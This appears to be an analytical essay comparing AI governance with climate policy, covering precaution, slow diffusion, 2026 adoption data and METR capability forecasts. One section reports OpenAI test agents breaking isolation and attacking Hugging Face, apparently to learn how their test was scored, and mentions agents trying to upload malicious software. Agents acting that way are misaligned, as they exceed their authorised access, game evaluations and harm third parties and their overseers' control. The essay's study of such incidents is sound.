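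The difference can reverse the advice. If only use reveals whether the system in the worked example is dangerous, a government that waits learns nothing and gets 0. If it instead allows a trial at a tenth of full scale, and the trial reveals the truth, it earns 1 in the first period. With probability 0.7 the system proves safe and earns 10 in the second period. With probability 0.3 the government is left with a tenth of the harm, a loss of 4. The expected total is 6.8 (1 + 7 − 1.2), well above the 5 from deploying everywhere and almost as much as it would get if it could learn the truth without using the system.

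*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar argument for a single firm choosing whether to deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. If the firm waits, it keeps its options open but learns nothing about how AI works in its own organisation, whereas a pilot provides that knowledge at limited cost. The irreversible part of the firm's decision is its own spending, not harm to others. A pilot can also miss dangers that appear only at scale or after several years.

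Koh and Sanguanmoo include both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may take more risk than society would like because it keeps a large share of the gains or bears only part of the harm. The regulator sets a speed limit, a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, and revises the cap as information comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case, across everything the firm might privately learn and however much it likes risk. Roughly, the cap stops a reckless firm, while a firm that goes more slowly than the cap is being cautious in a way that also benefits everyone else. The speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

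Amodei's proposed waiting period is a rule of this general kind. However, the proof leaves out most of the practical difficulty, because it doesn't determine where the limit should be, who should decide it or how anyone would enforce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also don't call for immediate restrictions. They consider the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal. They published this in May 2026, less than two months before the attack on Hugging Face, which weakens their remark about harm. Their point about learning still counts against an early pause, and it matches Amodei's reason for doubting that a slowdown in 2023 would have helped.

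### From parallels to instructions

One objection is that these parallels give people working on AI little to act on. A reader who works on climate made this point in reply to a similar article by Schwab, saying that many of the parallels seemed true but were mainly reasons for pessimism about whether people can act wisely on fast-moving, politicised problems.

Schwab agreed that the article was more diagnostic than prescriptive and offered three suggestions. Legislators could require AI models to pass specific capability tests before release. Treaties could penalise withdrawal, for example by restricting market access, because countries could leave the Paris Agreement without penalty. AI campaigners could work through organisations that politicians already trust, as they trust climate groups after decades of effort. She took the ideas about tests and withdrawal partly from the Montreal Protocol,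 the treaty that protects the ozone layer. She also conceded that AI's rapid progress makes the tests hard to specify, as it does compute thresholds. Her suggestions are reasonable, but two of them would suit a slow problem equally well, and none of them settles what a government should do while the evidence is incomplete.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock reject strict precaution because it could drive AI development abroad and delay its benefits. They also think it gives little guidance on what to regulate, since it starts from uncertainty about the risks. But they don't want governments to wait either, because competent institutions take a long time to build. The climate record supports this last point. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, says today's climate institutions are the result of forty years of work and are still inadequate, though enormous compared with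 what exists for loss of control over AI.

Winter and Bullock recommend that governments prepare to regulate AI by introducing reporting requirements and whistleblower protections, setting up channels for sharing information with allies, writing definitions that officials can update without a new statute, and building the capacity to test models before release. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers some money and AI companies very little, although compulsory testing could well cost companies more if it delayed releases.

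In the worked example, Winter and Bullock's plan improves the government's chance of learning the truth, but that knowledge has value only if it comes while the government can still prevent the irreversible step. They want to avoid heavy regulation in the short term and use the new powers once they are clearly necessary. That would work for a danger that becomes clear while officials can still contain it. If a model's parameters are already public, the government might learn exactly what had gone wrong through better institutions and still be unable to withdraw the model.

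## The view that AI's effects will also take decades

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, however fast the models improve. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They reject the assumption, shared by both views so far, that AI's effects will follow closely behind its capabilities.

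The word "normal" is slightly misleading here, because Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies and think AI could matter about as much. They deny only that AI will spread in a fundamentally different way from those technologies. In a 2026 interview, Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the effects to arrive "over a period of decades, not months or years".

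### From a method to reorganised work

*AI as Normal Technology* divides progress into stages, each with its own speed limit. The table follows Narayanan's slides of the same title from a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | A code editor with built-in AI | Systems that can do a task but not reliably | Trials of how much a tool helps professionals |
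| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Time to learn, concerns about safety | Surveys |
| Reorganised work | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Economic statistics |

Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, though they suspect that researchers slow progress by neglecting unfashionable ideas, as they did with neural networks for decades.

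AI products take longer to develop where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's AI unit, could learn chess within hours by playing against itself because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets the cars drive in more situations and the data from those drives improves the software. But a crash can kill someone, so developers could add only a few new situations each round, and the process took over two decades. Offices have a milder version of the same problem, because employees carry much of an organisation's knowledge in their heads and an AI product has to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each firm.

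For this reason Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmarks as a guide to AI's effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Hinton made a similar mistake in 2016, when he said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan cites projections that radiology will grow for decades, and adds that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at any identified task. Hinton understood deep learning as well as anyone and still misjudged what would happen to the job, though this is only one failed forecast, and critics of AI often cite it.

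People also need time to change their habits, even when a product is free. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the authors' reply to critics, gives an example. Nearly a year after OpenAI released the first reasoning models, hardly anyone was using them. Their use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This supports the view that people adopt new technology slowly, but it also suggests that a good product can remove a barrier almost at once.

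Reorganising work is harder to speed up, because it often requires many people to change together. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite obvious drawbacks. Organisations that help firms adopt AI described similar problems in the OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence*. They said managers are often unsure whether AI will pay for itself, struggle to identify which problems it could solve, and underestimate how much of the business they would need to change.

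### The precedent of factory electrification

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to the machines. Owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved them little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work. This required new buildings, new ways of controlling production, and workers with more autonomy, whom firms had to hire and train differently. Nobody knew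 the best arrangement in advance, so industries had to find it by experiment.

The IMF (2025) draws the same lesson from steam, electricity and computers. It describes AI's contribution to productivity as modest so far and expects the full benefits to require new kinds of organisation.

The precedent shows that a powerful technology can take 40 years to affect productivity, but not that AI will take as long. A factory owner with a sound building had good reason to keep it until it wore out, whereas an office can change its software in a week. AI might also help people redesign their work, which a dynamo could not. If an AI system could do an employee's whole job, the firm might not need to reorganise at all.

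Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years, thinks much depends on whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside the technology, so a better technical design wouldn't remove them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of medicine in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. The three authors don't treat that delay as fixed, and one of their aims is to find out how to make drug testing faster. If they succeed, AI will spread sooner than the precedent suggests.

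For now, the evidence about whole jobs supports this view. No model in Hong's office test met the standard for an employee, so firms still have to work out which tasks to give to AI and who checks the results.

*AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies, because a slow start can be followed by very fast change. It also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, so the two sides disagree less about the next decade of work than about what comes afterwards.

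### What slow diffusion would mean for the climate comparison

If diffusion sets the pace of AI's effects, the relevant comparison with climate is between two changes that each take decades: replacing power plants, vehicles and heating systems, and replacing working methods. It is no longer between a warming trend and a model that leads for seven weeks. A hospital that needs five years to change its procedures will skip most of the models released in that time, and so will its regulator.

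Gradual policy would then have time to work. A government could set rules for AI in medicine, see what happens in the first hospitals to use it, and revise the rules before most others adopted it. Taking three years to pass a law would be tolerable. Narayanan and Kapoor say people needn't "fret as much about the speed of capability development" and should concentrate on how AI is used. They favour resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, over trying to stop dangerous systems from existing.

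On this view, AI's risks are also more like those of emissions. A coal plant warms the planet when it burns coal, not when it is designed. If AI also does harm mainly when people use it, governments can act where it is used, such as in banks, schools and hospitals, many of which already have regulators.

On this view, a slowdown at the frontier targets the wrong stage. A waiting period like Amodei's acts on methods, but Kapoor and colleagues argue that people and organisations determine how quickly AI affects society. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they observe that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share its chief executives' belief that capability determines what happens to society.

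But the argument is about averages, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect sectors to change on different timescales, so policy could come too early for medicine and too late for software. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong rather than slightly wrong. In that case, a government that had planned for change over decades would be badly unprepared.

### What the 2026 evidence can show

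The broadest measure of adoption comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks firms whether they use AI. The share using it rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. At half a percentage point a month, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms. It may happen sooner, because technologies often spread fastest in the middle of the process. The survey also counts a shop whose owner drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a bank that has rebuilt its back office around AI. It doesn't measure how much firms use AI or whether they gain from it.

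*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This is roughly what we would expect from the precedent of electrification. However, the question treats a firm that saved a few thousand dollars the same as one that halved its costs, so the share could stay flat while the effects grew. Managers may also find it hard to separate AI's effect on profit from everything else that happened that year.

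The most revealing evidence is a study of software by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which follows the work through several stages. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Most of the gain disappeared along the way. Someone still has to decide what to build and check that it works, and AI doesn't give users more time to try new programs. But releases and downloads don't include software that firms write for their own use, and people may take time to adopt new programs. A 30% increase in releases would also be a large change in most industries.

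Early adoption, however, can be very fast when a product is cheap and runs on a phone that people already own. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users four years after its release, while electricity took decades to reach that many people.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the number of people who use a technology is a poor measure of how much they use it. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% within three. But a computer was expensive, and its buyers may have spent far more hours on it. Narayanan compares the 40% with an estimate that AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which would mean that people get about a quarter more done in the hours when they use AI. The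 estimates date from the early years of chatbots, so they can't show how heavily people use AI now.

Revenue is a better guide to that, since many business customers pay by usage. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its recent sales projected over a full year) was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source quoted by Reuters. This growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that organisations are barely using AI. But customers may be spending some of this money on experiments that they will later abandon, and the two companies' combined $105 billion is only about 0.1% of world output.

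The early years of electrification might also have combined fast-growing spending with little visible profit. But a disappointing technology would show the same pattern, as would the first two or three years of a very rapid change, so these measures can't yet show whether AI's effects will take years or decades. They do count against the most extreme forecasts, in which AI would already have transformed most offices. When critics asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". That still seems a reasonable forecast for most workplaces, but it already looks wrong for software security, judging by the surge in disclosed flaws in June.

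### Harm that needs no adoption

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

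Hugging Face had not chosen to use these agents, and the harm occurred without any firm having to reorganise its work or any customer having to learn anything. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mention another case in which OpenAI's agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software.

These incidents are a serious problem for the 2025 essay's view that AI's risks come "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". The essay treated the speed of capability progress as a side issue because of that premise. If a developer's own tests can cause harm, slow adoption elsewhere does not protect against that harm.

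The authors accept much of this. They say they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity while remaining weak in others.

They still defend the rest of the view. They think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack, so they blame OpenAI's neglect as much as the agents' abilities, and they want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They regard cyberattacks as unusual because agents can carry them out without human help, and they recommend defences against specific dangers, including biological and military ones, over a general fear of rogue AI. They also point out that the agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and that the public learned of it while the agents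 were still far from able to cause serious harm. On this account, the incident was the kind of early warning to expect if danger grows gradually.

It is a fair reply to this incident, which could have been much worse. But safety practices also have to spread through organisations, and by Kapoor and Narayanan's own account, a leading AI company had not applied the ones it needed. If organisations are slow to change, AI companies may be slow to adopt protections while their models improve every few weeks. Partly for this reason, Kapoor and Narayanan want standards for how these companies govern themselves, and they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability. But if control has to keep pace, the speed at which capability improves matters again.

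The limits on how fast AI can be adopted also restrain careful users more than reckless ones. A hospital can't rely on a system that makes a dangerous mistake in one case out of fifty, and it has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own staff. A criminal can tolerate many failed attempts and doesn't need anyone's approval. The obstacles that slow AI's spread through medicine or law therefore offer much less protection against deliberate misuse.

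Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide notes that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and doubt the other. The 2026 evidence makes it sensible to do so. Governments may well have years to adjust their rules as AI spreads through hospitals and law firms. They can't count on the same delay inside AI companies, where one test led to an attack that ended a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

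## How far ahead warming and AI capability can be projected

If control over AI has to keep pace with capability, governments need some idea of how capable models will be in a few years. Climate policy has had this kind of forecast for decades. From a rough estimate of how much CO2 people will emit by 2050, scientists can estimate roughly how much warming it will cause. AI researchers can extend past trends, but two reasonable ways of doing this give forecasts that differ about 2,500-fold after five years.

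### Warming per tonne of CO2

Climate scientists call the nearly constant ratio of warming to total CO2 emissions the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE). At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, and with emissions of roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, a decade adds:

0.45°C × 400 ÷ 1,000 = 0.18°C

Human-caused warming is currently faster than this, at 0.27°C per decade, because TCRE leaves out methane, other gases and the fall in aerosols.

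Warming is nearly proportional to total CO2 emissions partly by luck. Each extra tonne of CO2 traps slightly less heat than the last, because the CO2 already in the air absorbs much of the radiation that CO2 can absorb. But land and sea take up a smaller share of emissions as the total grows, so more of each extra tonne stays in the air. These effects roughly cancel out. The temperature in 2060 therefore depends on how much CO2 people have emitted by then, and hardly at all on when they emitted it.

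The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave the transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions (TCRE) a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. At 40 billion tonnes a year, a decade of emissions would add 0.11 to 0.25°C, and five decades would add 0.54 to 1.26°C. The range widens with time, but its upper end stays 2.3 times its lower end.

### How old projections turned out

Some climate projections are now old enough to check. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 of them with measured temperatures up to 2017. Fourteen came from papers published between 1970 and 1993, and three from the IPCC's first three assessments. The paper also examined the IPCC's 2007 projection but left it out of the main count because ten years of data were too few to judge it.

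Ten of the 17 projections matched the observations to within the 95% uncertainty range. Four showed too much warming and three too little.

A projection can go wrong because the scientist misunderstood the climate, or because people emitted more or less than the scientist assumed. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues used forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause, in watts per square metre. They divided the warming by the change in forcing and multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of CO2:

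implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Suppose a scientist in the 1980s projected 0.9°C of warming from a rise in forcing of 1.8 watts per square meter. People then emitted less than expected, so forcing rose by only 1.2 watts and the world warmed by 0.6°C. The temperature projection was 50% too high. But the projected and actual warming were both 0.5°C per watt, which implies 1.85°C for a doubling of CO2, so the scientist predicted the climate's response correctly and only overestimated emissions.

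On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched. The best-known projection that does better on this measure is James Hansen's from 1988, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. His middle scenario, which he considered perhaps the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. Much of the error came from its forcing, which rose 27% faster than in reality, mainly because Hansen overestimated future methane and halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. Correcting for this leaves an overestimate of roughly 20%, which is within the uncertainty.

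The test also shows which projections were accurate by luck. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection got the temperature almost right because he assumed too sensitive a climate and too little forcing, and the two errors offset each other. Several other models of that decade had similar offsetting errors. They were too sensitive because they ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, and they left out every greenhouse gas except CO2.

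In *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, Gavin Schmidt (2019), who co-wrote the study, argues that the separation is justified because emissions depend on human behaviour and not on physics. Under his post, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. replied that the study had confirmed what was long obvious, that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". Another reader compared climate projections to a doctor's estimates of cancer risk for smoking one and two packs of cigarettes a day, which aren't wrong if the patient smokes one and a half.

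A government deciding how far to cut emissions needs estimates of how much warming a given level of emissions would cause. A government planning flood defences also needs to know how much people will actually emit, and past projections did poorly at this. Most overestimated future CO2 concentrations, and some had them growing up to twice as fast as they did. Old warming projections can be corrected for errors in forcing, but the correction is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how much aerosols have offset the forcing, and it works badly for scenarios in which forcing levels off.

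The early projections are also impressive because they went against the recent trend. In the 1970s the Earth had been cooling for a few decades, as Schmidt points out in NASA's *Study Confirms Climate Models are Getting Future Warming Projections Right*. Extending that trend would have meant forecasting more cooling, but some scientists projected warming because they had a theory of how CO2 affects the climate.

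### Where climate projections are weak

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2, after the oceans have had time to adjust. The IPCC's likely range in 2021 was 2.5 to 4°C, and the largest source of uncertainty is how clouds will respond. Some of the newest climate models warm by more than 5°C, which is hard to reconcile with past warming. The IPCC therefore combined the models with observations and other evidence for its temperature projections, instead of simply averaging all the models. A simple average will probably project too much warming.

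Climate models did not predict the record warmth of 2023 and 2024. Schmidt wrote in *Nature* in 2024 that models couldn't explain the heat of 2023, when monthly records were broken by up to 0.2°C, or about seven years of warming at the present rate. Researchers have since pointed to El Niño (a periodic warming of the Pacific), cleaner shipping fuel and a loss of low cloud, but they still disagree about how much each contributed. Because 2025 was cooler, this looks more like a failure to forecast single years than a failure of the long-term projection. It would be more serious if the loss of cloud turned out to be a lasting response to warming.

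Projections are also much less reliable for particular places. Models consistently project that land will warm faster than the sea and that the Arctic will warm fastest, but for many regions they differ on whether rainfall will increase or decrease. TCRE is therefore more useful to a finance ministry setting a carbon tax than to a city planning a reservoir. It also describes gradual average warming and leaves out abrupt shifts in the climate system.

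### How METR measures AI

Researchers treat METR's time horizon as something close to a thermometer for AI capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it to express that capability in human terms. METR now uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a skilled person from a second to more than 20 hours. It pays professionals to do many of the tasks while being timed, and each AI model then attempts every task several times.

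METR fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon can be far shorter. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, it is about 1.2 hours. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, because models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

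Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so METR summarises the trend as a doubling time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated it at 196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. The estimate depends on the set of tasks as well as the starting date. On METR's previous set, the doubling time since 2024 was 108.9 days.

### Two trends from the same data

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at 320 minutes. The table projects that figure forward at the slowest and fastest of the three rates, alongside the range of warming from CO2 emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year.

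| Years ahead | Horizon, doubling every 196.5 days | Horizon, doubling every 88.6 days | Fast ÷ slow | Warming from CO2 | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 hours | 93 hours | 4.8 | 0.011–0.025°C | 2.3 |
| 2 | 70 hours | 1,600 hours | 23 | 0.022–0.050°C | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3,300 hours | 8.5 million hours | 2,500 | 0.054–0.126°C | 2.3 |

After five years, the slow trend reaches tasks that would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work, and the fast trend reaches tasks that would take about 4,200 years. METR counts only tasks that don't split easily, and it is hard to think of a 4,200-year task that people couldn't divide among themselves, so the measure probably becomes meaningless well before the fast trend gets that far.

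METR fits an exponential because that curve best describes the past, and it says it has seen no sign of growth slowing. But it warns that the early part of a levelling-off curve looks exponential, and that small changes in the data would enormously change the estimated level of any plateau.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, providing an early test of the two trends. By then, the slow trend implied a time horizon of about 7 hours and the fast trend about 9. METR measured 12 hours, which is closer to the fast trend. But the result is consistent with both trends because its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

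The comparison with climate is somewhat unfair to AI forecasters because it depends on the unit used to measure AI progress. The longer doubling time is 2.2 times the shorter one, so the fast trend contains 2.2 times as many doublings over any period. That is almost the same ratio as for TCRE, and the gap reaches 2,500 only because doublings compound. If each doubling were an equal step in ability, forecasts of AI ability would be about as uncertain as forecasts of warming for a given amount of CO2. Epoch AI's capability index is easier to extend because it rises by a fairly steady number of points a year, although nobody can say what a given rise would mean in practice.

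Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR puts GPT-4 at under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two years later, at an hour. Models passed through the easier range in those two years, which may explain part of the fast growth since 2023. It can't explain the growth after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were already well beyond 30 minutes.

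### The ceiling of the test

METR's figures have become less certain as models have improved. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow and so inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent figures by up to 20%, so the 320 minutes in the table, which predates it, is probably too high. This hardly affects the forecast, because at the fast rate a 20% cut delays the projection by only about four weeks.

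Other choices matter more, as METR (2026) explained when it reviewed its own assumptions that month. Leaving out publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of them. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed also lowers the horizon, from 12 hours to 9, even though it improves the model's results. This happens because occasional failures on trivial tasks flatten the fitted curve, which makes it cross 50% at a longer task length.

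Long tasks are the hardest to measure. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. In its analysis, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so METR has few tasks long enough to test the best models. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Even the slow trend in the table passes 16 hours within a year.

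Thermometers keep working as the world warms, and each extra year of data makes the trend clearer. AI researchers, by contrast, have to keep building harder tests as systems improve, and each new test may give a slightly different trend.

In November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes exponential gains on some tasks but weaker results on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical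 arguments.

This supports an older criticism. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR based its human completion times on a small, biased sample of people. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than real work, since a computer can score them and they involve no colleagues. If these faults stayed constant, they would distort the length of the horizon but not its growth rate. But they may not stay constant, because developers can train models most easily on tasks that a computer can check, so scores on such tasks may improve faster than performance on other work.

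The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, with doubling times of two to six months. According to a later note by METR (2026), horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen than for software, partly because the models see poorly. The same note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A government therefore can't use a single doubling time to predict when AI will be able to do a particular job.

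### The record of the forecasters

Human forecasts of AI benchmark scores have mostly been too cautious, even though people can consider more than one trend and so might do better than a fitted line. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and people with a strong forecasting record, asked about FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. As Bengio and colleagues report, experts gave AI a 50% chance of reaching 55% on the undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems in the meantime, so the tests aren't identical, but the forecast was clearly years too slow. FRI has concluded that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

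Scenario writers have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario that several of its members had written. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on the measurable quantities at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By November, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considered the latest evidence on AI's contribution to AI research several months ahead of the scenario. These grades aren't directly comparable, but they show how much a forecaster's record can depend on when someone checks it.

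Longer AI forecasts can't be graded yet, so the best available test is whether they stay stable, and they don't. AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance moved from 2060 in its 2022 survey to 2047 in its 2023 survey, and a 13-year shift in one year makes the forecast little help with a 20-year plan.

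Forecasters also disagree with one another at any given time. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus put the arrival of the first general AI system in October 2032. Experts surveyed by FRI that spring gave a median of 2050, assuming such a system arrives this century. Part of the gap comes from FRI's demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even so, estimates that differ by nearly two decades, partly because of definitions, are a poor basis for a legal deadline.

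Inside information hasn't made AI progress easy to project either. In November METR reported on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities had advanced since October 2025 at about twice the rate of the previous year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. It attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to research work done by AI. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The estimate relies partly on unreleased models, which few outsiders can test, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. If the growth of time horizons has sped up as much, even the fast column in the table is too slow.

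### From training loss to harm

AI does have one relationship that resembles TCRE. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment of a text, and the training loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as developers use more computing power, more data and larger models. A common form is:

*L* = *E* + *a* ÷ *C*^*b*

*L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power used for training, and *E* is the part of the loss that more computing power cannot remove. Researchers estimate *E*, *a* and *b* from small training runs and use them to forecast the loss of a very expensive one. Bengio and colleagues report that the pattern has held as models grew a million-fold. They add that scaling laws are "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", and may fail at scales nobody has tried.

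Customers and regulators care about what a model can do, and the loss is a poor guide to that. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task about 1% of the time. Its success rate rises to 12% at 90% accuracy per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. Someone who measures only completed tasks will see an ability appear from almost nothing, even though accuracy per step improved gradually.

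Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. In this example, a forecaster who measured the steps could have seen the jump coming, so part of the surprise comes from counting only complete successes. But harm often requires complete success, since half a working cyberattack does little damage. The forecaster also has to know in advance what the steps are. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, and a forecaster could not have predicted from any law relating loss to computing power that anyone would try this.

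Harm from AI is harder to project than capability, because it also depends on who uses a model, for what purpose and against what defences. A forecast of what OpenAI's agents could do would not have included the company's failure to isolate them before they attacked Hugging Face. Climate damage likewise depends on more than temperature, since the same flood does far more harm in a crowded city than on empty land. But climate scientists can at least project temperature decades ahead and then examine what it would do to a given city.

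### Whether AI has a law of its own

A true counterpart to TCRE would specify what AI systems can do for a given amount of input, whatever the year. Scaling laws predict only the loss, and only while the training method stays the same. Studies cited by Bengio and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. At those rates, a given amount of computing power could achieve in four years what would take 16 to about 1,300 times as much today.

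The inputs to AI may be easier to project than its capabilities. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and Bengio and colleagues think chip and energy supplies would allow this to continue until around 2030. It is less certain that investors will keep paying for it. Climate scientists can't predict emissions either, but they can say how much warming each level would cause, whereas AI forecasters can't say what capabilities a given amount of computing power would produce.

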